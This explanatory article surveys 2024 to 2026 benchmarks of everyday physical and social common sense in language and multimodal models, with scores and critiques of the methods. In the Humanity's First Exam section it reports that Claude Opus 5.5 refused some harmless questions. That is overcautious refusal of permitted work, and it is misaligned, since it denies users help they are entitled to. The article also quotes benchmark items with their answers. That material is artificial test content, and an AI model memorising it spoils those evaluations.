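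Language models can partly overcome reporting bias because they can learn from indirect evidence as well as direct statements. A recipe may warn against using bananas that are still green, which implies that they later change colour, and someone may describe a raincoat as banana yellow. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which earlier language models did badly on knowledge that people get through their senses, and others in which models trained only on text had still learned a substantial amount of it. In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested language models for reporting bias directly. The models were better than simple counting at judging common events that people rarely mention, but they overestimated very rare events even more than the text did.

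### Testing one concept at a time

When a model gets a question about everyday life wrong, the cause can be hard to identify. For example, a wrong answer about what someone believes is in a transparent box may come from faulty reasoning about the person or a wrong interpretation of "transparent". Ivanova and colleagues designed EWoK to test single concepts such as left, friend and bigger.

Each EWoK item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, the piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on his right. A model that understands this should satisfy both

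P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)

P(target 2 | context 1) < P(target 2 | context 2)

where P(target | context) is the probability the model gives to the target sentence after reading that context. Each target is plausible in one context and implausible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by knowing which sentence is more common in general. This removes a shortcut that would work for "the fox chased the rabbit", which is more common than the reverse.

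The first version has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from materials (you can fold fabric and pour a liquid) to social relations (the person who pays your salary is your boss). In 2024 Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 freely available language models, and all of them did worse overall than people. The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, like the one in the piano example. Their accuracy also depended strongly on the length of an item and how common its words were, which hardly affected people's accuracy. This suggests that the models were relying on patterns in wording. However, the largest model had 70 billion parameters and all 20 are now old, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge the models of 2026.

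Coverage also depends on how much people have written in a language. Global PIQA, a 2025 test of everyday physical knowledge, uses questions researchers wrote by hand in more than 100 languages. Many of the questions are about local foods and customs. The best models did well overall but clearly worse in languages with little text online. Children who grow up speaking those languages learn just as much about pouring and cutting as English-speaking children do.

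### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a harder test in English, and its makers presented it for two years as one that ordinary people passed and language models failed. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Each has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs. In one published question, Beth puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg fries in it. The test-taker has enough numbers to calculate how many cubes she put in, but must answer how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The sensible answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan.

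| Date | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| Human baseline | Nine people | 83.7% |

The first two scores come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard, and the June score from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The September score comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard, which also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6 per cent. The company warns that it could not recheck the figures against the original, but the project's own website also suggests that models have caught up with people. By 21 November 2026, SimpleBench had crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in its slogan, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", and the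 claim that people outperformed every model tested.

A model's score of 86.6 per cent on SimpleBench, against 83.7 per cent for nine human participants, doesn't show that models have overtaken people. The participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if every answer were independent, chance alone would put a margin of about five points either way on the human score, so the model is level with this group. Individual scores also varied, and Tabbit gives the highest as 95.4 per cent. No children took part, so SimpleBench doesn't measure how a model compares with a ten-year-old.

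The gap has closed for short questions in English text. A leading model of late 2026 correctly answers that dead cows stay dead and that ice melts in a hot pan, and it handles trick questions on such facts about as well as an ordinary adult.

### The same question sixteen times

A right answer doesn't prove that a model represents the situation. The network that predicted orbits was almost perfectly accurate without having learned Newton's law. If a language model does represent where the peanuts are, its answer should stay the same when Joe has a different name but change when the peanuts are in a different place.

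In November 2026 a Google team published a test of this kind of consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of easy questions. Each family has an original question and three variants with different names, a different order or different details, but the same underlying task. The researchers put each question to each of 18 models six times. If a model is right c times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is

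C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model that is right five times out of six gets 5/15, or a third. To get the family's score, the researchers multiply the results for its four questions, which gives the chance of sixteen right answers in a row. A single mistake in 24 attempts therefore cuts a family's score from 1 to a third.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on single attempts and 92.4 per cent on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 per cent on single attempts but 63.0 per cent on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. These figures include questions about pictures, which caused most of the mistakes. On the text-only families, the nine highest-ranked models scored between 83 and 97 per cent.

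GPT-6.2 Astra was more consistent than its 97.8 per cent accuracy alone would suggest. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got sixteen in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because it answered nearly every question correctly each time and got a few wrong almost every time. The models can't simply have memorised the wording, because they did about as well on the variants as on the originals and most of the questions are unpublished.

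The questions were also unusually difficult for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries. People made mistakes too, answering the original questions in the final test correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could solve. One discarded question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered it with the name of a real treaty. The researchers didn't ask these people the same question six times, so the test can't show whether they are more consistent than the models.

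Other results count against the idea that models work from a stable picture of the situation. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four variants and got the other three right on every attempt. Someone who understood the task should rarely do that. However, different models often failed on the same variant. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, and it accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed attempts. Such variants may be harder in ways their writers overlooked. That would help explain the failures, but it would still mean that changes that look trivial to a person can greatly affect a model's performance.

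Models sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, which is the clearest sign that they are relying on familiar patterns over the details given. For example, they may give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after somebody has changed the detail that made it a riddle. An AI judge classed about 8 per cent of the wrong answers as either this mistake or accepting a false premise. Together, these made up fewer than one in a hundred of all answers, so such mistakes are now rare among these models, at least on this test.

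A model can also give a wrong answer when it is able to work out the right one. In 42 cases, mostly from small models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Models were generally more reliable when they reasoned more before answering. On families of questions about arithmetic and symbols, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5 per cent with high reasoning effort and 55.1 per cent with low effort.

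Davis wrote in 2015 that what people and AI systems find difficult is "almost opposite", and this was still largely true of the models of 2026. Across 19 types of question, people tended to do worse where the models did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would mean the orders were exactly reversed). People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects in pictures.

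There is less evidence about how well models combine facts. EWoK tests one concept at a time and *Humanity's First Exam* one ability at a time, to make failures easy to interpret. *Humanity's First Exam* also has only four families of questions about physical common sense, compared with 40 about arithmetic, sorting and other manipulation of numbers and symbols. SimpleBench mixes domains, as in the question about ice cubes, but its reported results don't show whether a model that is right about the hot pan would also be right about a cold one. Davis's staked plant would make a good family of questions for testing this, with one about string tied to a stake and others about a cobweb, a stake made of string and a plant growing out of rock.

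## Everyday physics in pictures and video

Someone who writes a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan has already picked out the relevant facts, the ice and the heat, but a photograph of the same kitchen also shows the tiles and spoons. To answer a question about the photograph, a multimodal model has to find the relevant objects, judge their sizes and distances, and predict what will happen. In 2026 the best models were still much worse at this than people, although they were improving very quickly on some tasks.

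### Two more books on a shelf

In October 2026 the companies Scale AI and Elorian released a test of what people infer from a scene at a glance. The test, described in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), has 522 questions, 288 about still images and 234 about silent video clips. Half the clips last less than 76 seconds, but the longest runs for 28 minutes. Every question is open-ended, so a model can't succeed by ruling out wrong options.

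Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept only 15 per cent after three rounds of checks. The reviewers rejected questions if enlarging part of the picture would make the answer obvious, because they wanted to test inference and not just eyesight. They also rejected questions that needed calculation or specialist knowledge, and any they didn't all agree on.

One question that survived shows a library shelf full of law journals and asks whether two more white volumes, the same size as those already there, would fit between a light blue book and the separator near it. GPT-6 Astra answered that they would not, because the blue book was almost against the separator. The reference answer is that they would, because there are gaps along the row and pushing the leaning books upright and to the left makes plenty of room. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)*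 (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave the wrong answer on all three attempts.

The question requires very little physics. Books are rigid, they slide along a shelf, and a leaning book takes up more of the shelf than an upright one. But the question is slightly unfair because it leaves unclear whether anyone may move the books, and a careful reader who assumed not might agree with the models. The same three models also got a less ambiguous question wrong. Asked which way the wind was blowing a striped flag, they answered right to left across the picture, when it was blowing towards the camera.

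In several of its published mistakes, GPT-6 Astra treated things that overlap in the picture as if they touched or lined up in space. It answered that a white-haired man could touch a light pole that was out of his reach. It also answered that if the letter T fell straight down from a Wal-Mart sign, it would land on a stop sign, although the stop sign was below the T only in the image.

A second model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against a list of required points. The answer counts as correct only if it makes all of them. Twenty annotators answered the same questions to provide the human baseline.

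| | All questions | Time and cause | Space and objects | Patterns and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 43.3% | 41.1% | 44.1% |

The first column also includes questions about people's roles and intentions, on which most models did worst. Later in October, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4 per cent. The margin of error is about four points either way, so Gemini 4 Argon is level with GPT-6 Astra.

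GPT-6 Astra is, by comparison, expert at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that very few people could solve. A FrontierMath problem includes exactly the information the solver needs, but in the library the solver has to notice that the books are leaning and realise that this matters.

A model with a high overall score can also be very weak in one area. On the 27 questions about what someone or something in the scene could reach, GPT-6 Astra scored only 22 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 per cent. The figures are rough because there were so few questions, but the difference is about ten questions.

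The models needed the pictures. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra the questions without them, its score fell to 6.6 per cent. Its correct answers were mostly lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could touch the conductor, and it often changed its answer on the next attempt.

### Puzzles made for children

The annotators who set the human baseline for Humanity's Sixth Sense were adults. Two other tests from 2026 also compare models with children.

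For *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) took ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 candidate images from the internet and wrote questions for those that needed little reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts independently checked each question, and 388 passed. The tasks include following a tangled line, finding the shadow that matches an object, and counting the blocks in a pile.

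Adults scored 94.1 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, about 15 points above the next best. In a pilot study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did about 20 per cent worse than six-year-olds.

| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Find the matching shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| Complete a flat pattern | 100% | 52.5% | 32.5% |
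| Find the two that are the same | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Follow the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

The models often lost track of a line where it crossed another. A child can follow the line with a finger, but a model that answers in text has to keep track of one curve that has no name and looks just like its neighbours. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by giving 280 of the puzzles to image-generating programs and asking them to draw the solution on the picture. These programs did better on some of the puzzles where the language models did worst, especially following lines, but were still unreliable. Some of the language models' difficulty may therefore come from having to describe the picture in words.

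These puzzles involve little physics, but a model that can't tell which of two crossing cables leads to the lamp will also have trouble working out which one to unplug to turn it off.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with children, using data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. Psychologists had developed its six tasks to study children, and most of them use pictures. The tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, pattern puzzles and mental rotation. In the mental rotation task, the child sees a shape, a rotated copy of it and its mirror image, and has to pick the one that would match the original if turned.

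The tasks got harder or easier depending on how well each child was doing, so a five-year-old did not have to struggle with fractions. This makes raw percentages misleading, because abler children saw harder questions. Tan and colleagues instead estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the simplest version of the method, the chance of a right answer is

e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

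before any allowance for guessing. A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73 per cent chance. The researchers could then estimate how the children would have done on every question, including the ones they never saw.

GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and a range of smaller models answered each question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The models did well on mathematics, vocabulary and sentences, but on mental rotation every model scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even the three commercial models did poorly on the pattern puzzles.

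A model can't be equated with a child of a particular age. On mathematics, sentences and theory of mind, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models were closer to abler children. The other three tasks did not show this pattern. Compared with the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions. Children were also better at rotating flat silhouettes than solid shapes, while the opposite was true of the models.

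An earlier test, KiVA, came from a team that included the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. It shows an everyday object before and after a change, such as in colour, size, number or orientation, and the solver must apply the same change to a new object. Models from 2024 could usually tell what had changed, but they had trouble working out how it had changed and applying the rule to another object. Children aged three to five were much better at this. As with mental rotation, the models had more trouble turning an object than recolouring it.

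### Possible and impossible events

Unlike the tests described so far, IntPhys 2, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, directly tests whether a model can judge if an event could happen. It adapts the experiments on infants' looking times, using computer-generated videos in possible and impossible versions. In the impossible ones, an object might vanish behind a screen, change into something else, jump from one place to another or pass through a solid obstacle. Most of the models tested at the time did no better than chance (50 per cent), while people were right nearly every time.

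The people in that comparison were adults, so it doesn't show how the models compare with babies.

In 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a test for programs that generate video, from films of real events involving solid objects, liquids, light, magnets and heat. They gave a program the start of a film and compared its continuation with what really happened. The leading programs of the time did badly, and how realistic a program's videos looked did not indicate how well they followed physics.

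IntPhys 2 and Physics-IQ tested models that are now old. The Physics-IQ result is still a useful warning about newer video generators, because viewers notice blurred fingers much sooner than a ball that speeds up for no reason.

### Failures of seeing and failures of inference

When a model answers that the two books won't fit, it may have estimated the gap wrongly, or estimated it correctly but not accounted for books sliding. More detailed vision would fix only the first mistake.

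Guo and colleagues tried to separate the two by sorting 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. They attributed 53 per cent to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. Another 41 per cent involved something the scene only implied, such as an earlier event or a person's intention. The model apparently had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion in only 5 per cent.

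These proportions are uncertain because Claude Opus 5 sorted the mistakes using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and the same mistake could often fit more than one category. In one case, GPT-6 Sol was shown a picture of a small robot lying upside down and asked what would have to happen for it to move by itself. It answered that the robot needed power and a program to turn its wheels. Most robots do need those things, but somebody would first have to turn this one over. It is unclear from the answer alone whether GPT-6 Sol failed to detect that the robot was upside down or detected it but didn't take it into account.

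The most common mistake, at 21 per cent of the total, was missing the decisive clue. Guo and colleagues classify this as a failure to infer something implied. If it were classified as a failure of perception instead, such failures would make up about three quarters of all the mistakes.

The researchers got better evidence by giving four of the models a program that let them work on a question in many steps, for example by cropping and enlarging the picture. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2 to 57.7 per cent. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3 per cent, the highest score of the four. Inspecting the picture more closely helped, so part of the original problem was that the models had overlooked things.

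However, the tools did not help with every kind of mistake. Across the four models, cases where the solver missed the decisive clue fell from 154 to 110, and cases where it misidentified something fell from 181 to 147. Cases where it mistook an overlap in the picture for contact or alignment in space hardly changed (102 to 101). An enlarged picture is still flat, so the solver still has to work out how far away everything is. Scores rose by about 31 points on questions about patterns but by only about 5 on questions about reach.

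More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-6 Astra generally did better with more effort, but on questions about what had happened before the picture, its score fell from 64 to 50 per cent when the researchers raised the effort from "high" to the next level. With tools, models sometimes started with the right answer and then abandoned it after further reasoning.

Misreading something visible accounted for 66 per cent of the mistakes on still images, whereas 57 per cent of the mistakes on video clips involved something implied. A clip has more moments when the decisive clue might appear, and the clue may appear only briefly.

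The cleanest experiment would be to ask a model the same question twice, once with a photograph and once with a written description of it. If the model failed only with the photograph, its problem would be seeing. The text results in the previous section suggest that this would happen often, since the leading models are good at short written questions about everyday physics. Results on *Humanity's First Exam* also suggest this, because most of the models' mistakes came from questions with pictures. But its picture and text questions were about different things, so this evidence is indirect.

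Even in the cleaner experiment, whoever described the shelf would have to decide whether to mention that the books are leaning. Mentioning it would give away most of the answer, but the question would be impossible to answer without it. Crouse and Forbus made the same kind of choice when they told their program that the rainwater was touching the air. Picking out the detail that matters takes both seeing and common sense, so no experiment is likely to separate mistakes in seeing perfectly from mistakes in common sense.

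### Large gains in under a year

Some kinds of visual reasoning have improved so fast that a score from the start of 2026 is a poor guide to the models at the end of it. In a test by Epoch AI, the model compares a photograph of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture with the instructions and has to find the mistake, such as a bracket that faces the wrong way. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model found 28 per cent of the mistakes in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra found about 80 per cent in September 2026.

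The test used only 60 photographs, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, an automatically written Chinese news brief. If so, the score rose from about 17 correct answers to 48. That rise is far too large to be luck, but a model's true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower than its score. GPT-6 Astra typically took about three minutes per photograph, which is too slow to help someone in the middle of assembling furniture.

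This task needs some of the same skills as BabyVision and the library shelf, since the model has to work out a solid structure from a flat picture. It is easier in one important way, because the model can compare the photograph with instructions that show the correct arrangement, whereas the shelf problem includes no diagram of the shelf with two more books on it.

In *Flat-Pack Bench*, Chetan, Cai and colleagues (2026) test models on videos of people assembling furniture. They ask which parts touched, in what order the person joined them, and which part in one scene is the same as a part in another. They report gaps in models' ability to reason about events over time, so the score of 80 per cent on single photographs shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well models follow an assembly on video.

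ARC-AGI-3 shows an even faster rise. This third version of Chollet's test replaces the fixed puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, leading models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026.

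ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one using features that OpenAI built for its own models. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model can keep only the notes it writes down between moves. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets long.

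| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the set-up alone changes the score by 80 points. The model could evidently work out the games, but it kept losing track of its reasoning in the standard set-up. Scores rose again in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 100 per cent in the one adapted to OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard set-up.

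ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their actions. For each level, it used the median for people who finished and left out anyone who got stuck, so the comparison did not favour GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's features, the model used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world by acting in it. But these worlds are much simpler than a kitchen, because the same action always has the same effect and the model can record a scene exactly. GPT-6 Astra's notes list the coordinates of the controls and the order in which to lengthen and shorten the parts of a mechanism, but a photograph of a bookshelf comes with no coordinates. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

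The same model can therefore learn a new game in fewer moves than most people, yet be wrong about the direction of the wind. One plausible reason is that the games provide a clear description of the scene and the solver has to find the rules, whereas everyone already knows how wind moves a flag and the difficulty is reading the scene. This is only a hypothesis, since the tests differ in many other ways, but it fits the finding that tools did little to reduce mistakes about depth.

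### Whether the comparisons are fair

People who doubt that models are so far behind have raised several objections to tests like these.

Some of the human groups are small. Only 20 people answered the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, apparently with one answer per question, or about 26 questions each. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the human score of 93.1 per cent would be about two points either way. Even if the annotators differed a lot from one another and the true margin were three times as wide, it would be much smaller than the gap of nearly 40 points. The choice of people matters more than their number, because the general public might do somewhat worse than paid annotators who answer carefully.

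The way researchers choose questions also raises the human score. Reviewers kept a question for Humanity's Sixth Sense only if they all agreed on the answer, so they removed the scenes that people disagree about. The test therefore fairly measures how often models miss what is obvious to people, but not how often people are right about scenes in general. The annotators were unsure about 63 of the questions and still got 85.7 per cent of those right.

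A related worry is that researchers pick questions because models fail on them, as Kelly and colleagues openly did for Humanity's First Exam. The selection rules for Humanity's Sixth Sense concern only the question and whether people agree on the answer. But researchers can also choose a whole subject because models are bad at it. Chen and colleagues observed that models fail at simple visual tasks and built BabyVision to study those failures, so a score of 49.7 per cent on it does not measure vision as a whole.

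This objection mostly does not apply to LEVANTE-bench, because psychologists designed its tasks to test children. Models accordingly get mixed results, scoring high on words and mathematics and very low on rotation. It is therefore the best evidence of the three that the gap in spatial reasoning is real and not produced by the choice of questions.

All-or-nothing grading can make a model look worse than it is. A model that makes each of two required points 70 per cent of the time, independently, will pass only 49 per cent of the time. But 71.5 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense have only one required point, so partial credit would make no difference to them. The grader, Claude Opus 5, is a more serious concern because it never sees the picture and has to treat the reference answer as correct. When Guo and colleagues had two models from other companies grade the same answers,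 those models agreed with Claude Opus 5 more than 95 per cent of the time. This rules out favouritism by one grader, but all three would mark a correct answer wrong if the reference answer were mistaken.

Models may also receive a worse picture than people do. Tan and colleagues shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels, but this probably isn't why the models failed at mental rotation. They did well on vocabulary with pictures of the same size, and a silhouette needs little detail. The limit on answer length may have mattered more. Tan and colleagues limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens per answer, while models in Humanity's Sixth Sense used an average of about 4,000 tokens for reasoning alone. A model that needed a long chain of reasoning to rotate a shape might have run out of tokens.

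In Humanity's Sixth Sense, the models got still images at close to full resolution, but most of them got videos as a series of shrunken frames. They received two frames per second of video, up to a limit of 500, with a lower limit for some models. In the longest clip, 500 frames is about one every three seconds, so a model could miss someone knocking over a glass and catching it. Raising the number of frames from 10 to 500 improved GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos by nearly 18 points. But it trailed people by 38.5 points on still images and 40.8 on videos, so missing frames can explain only a small part of the overall difference.

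Finally, claims that models understand less than children often rest on adult scores. The questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense are meant for an attentive adult, and one asks whether the cage around the shaft of a 1920s aircraft engine turns with the shaft. Many ten-year-olds would presumably get that wrong, so the human score of 93.1 per cent is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra understands a scene less well than a child. BabyVision provides some evidence that Gemini 3 Pro Preview does worse than six-year-olds, but only from a pilot study, and the furniture test suggests that newer models may have narrowed that gap. The firmest comparison with children is on mental rotation, where GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than chance.

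## Knowledge of other people

Everyday social knowledge includes what people can see, what they believe and want, what they will do, and which roles and norms apply. For example, someone walking past a woman who is patting her coat pockets at a front door can tell that she wants to get in, that she thought her keys were in the coat, and that she will probably search her bag next. The passer-by also assumes that she lives there, and knows that it is fine to ask if she needs help but not to go through her bag. As with everyday physics, the models of 2026 handled social knowledge much better in short written stories than in pictures and videos.

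### False beliefs in short stories

Researchers first tested language models with written versions of the false-belief task, which most children pass at four or five. In 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that some models passed too. The final version of his study, published in 2024, had 40 tasks of eight stories each. In some stories a character held a false belief and in others a true one, so a model couldn't succeed by always assuming the belief was false. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent.

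Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski's first results by making small changes to the stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. It gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent, when Sam couldn't read the label, and even when she had filled the bag herself.

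GPT-3.5 is now very old. In *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) considers most classic tests for children trivial for leading models once the tests are put into words, but did not test those models. Books and websites have discussed the Sally-Anne story at length, as Dhole points out, so a right answer to the original proves little.

Dhole tested two very small models, trained on text suited to children, with eleven multiple-choice questions per task. The larger model answered ten correctly on a written version of an infant false-belief experiment, but only seven on the Sally-Anne stories. The smaller model also got seven right on the Sally-Anne stories, but only four on a nearly identical task that used other stories about a moved object. With so few questions, some of this is luck. But if such a weak model can score 91 per cent on one version of the test, a high score on a few familiar stories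 is poor evidence that a model understands what other people believe.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote new stories to test whether a model can use a belief as well as state it. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words like "notices" and "believes", so the model has to work out for itself that nobody can see through the can. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all approved. Each story comes with three questions:

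- **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50 per cent.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
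| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always answered that people like Mary don't know about problems like the mould, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that the person would act as if they did. It was also worse at predicting behaviour than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, so newer models were not reliably better.

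Many of the judgement scores are far below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. The models often judged Mary by what the reader knows, much as a three-year-old points to the box because she knows the marble is there. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it gave the same answer, reasoning that the neighbour might know or suspect there was a snake.

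The behaviour scores are more trustworthy than the mental-state and judgement scores. Every story is about somebody who is unaware of something, so the right answer to the mental-state question is always "no", and the right answer to the judgement question is always that the action was reasonable. A model that always answered "no" would get full marks on mental states and none on judgement, which may explain why the tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 92 per cent on mental states while a version three times its size scored 62. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps turns out badly even if Mary couldn't have known. The behaviour question avoids both problems by offering two specific actions, so the low behaviour scores are the best evidence that models failed to use what they could state.

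### How much a reminder helps

Gu and colleagues then showed three models their own answer to the mental-state question before asking about behaviour and judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 97 per cent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o's rose from 50 to 83 per cent on behaviour, but only from 15 to 42 per cent on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made hardly any difference. The models could often use the mental state when it was in the prompt, but they didn't reliably infer it without being asked.

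Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, consider two explanations. A model may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They tried several kinds of help on three fairly small open models. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4 per cent of the mental-state questions right but only 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. They also briefly trained a small set of extra parameters on a similar question and its answer just before the test question, which brought the score to 69.7 per cent.

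Showing Llama a similar question with its answer, without any training, worked nearly as well for behaviour (66.0 per cent) but lowered the judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. If the example had led the model to consider what each person knows, it would probably have helped with both questions.

The gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the three models were at most 8.5 points better at identifying attitudes than at reasoning about beliefs. On DynToM, where people's mental states change over several scenes, Llama scored only 19.7 per cent overall, and giving it examples raised this to 32.6 per cent. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what models can do with help. However, the improvement doesn't prove that the models already had the knowledge, because the examples supply answers.

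Scores can also change a lot with the method. The same Llama model scored 54.6 per cent on judgement in Gu's tests, about twice its score in the tests by Saxena's team. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much of the gap between stating a belief and using it remains in them.

### People in pictures and videos

The viewer of a photograph has to work out from posture, clothes and movement who people are and what they are trying to do. The photograph contains no explicit statement that, for example, Mary is unaware of something.

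Humanity's Sixth Sense, the 2026 test of what people infer from a scene, has 110 questions on social understanding. About half concern people's beliefs, emotions and intentions, such as why a man in a video stops chasing a bus. The rest concern roles, norms and power. GPT-6 Astra answered 46.1 per cent of them correctly, its lowest score in the test's four areas, while people answered 89.1 per cent correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.8 per cent. Guo and colleagues found that social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models.

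GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 points lower on the social questions than on the whole test. Three quarters of the social questions use video, and most models score lower on video than on still images. But given GPT-6 Astra's average scores on images and videos, that mix should account for only about one and a half points of the gap.

In one question, the model must say whether the people around a light aircraft parked in a hangar are visitors or crew preparing it. The aircraft's access panels are open, so they are crew. According to Elorian, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "visitors" on every attempt. A model could make this mistake without any confusion about minds, by overlooking the panels or not knowing that only crew would open them.

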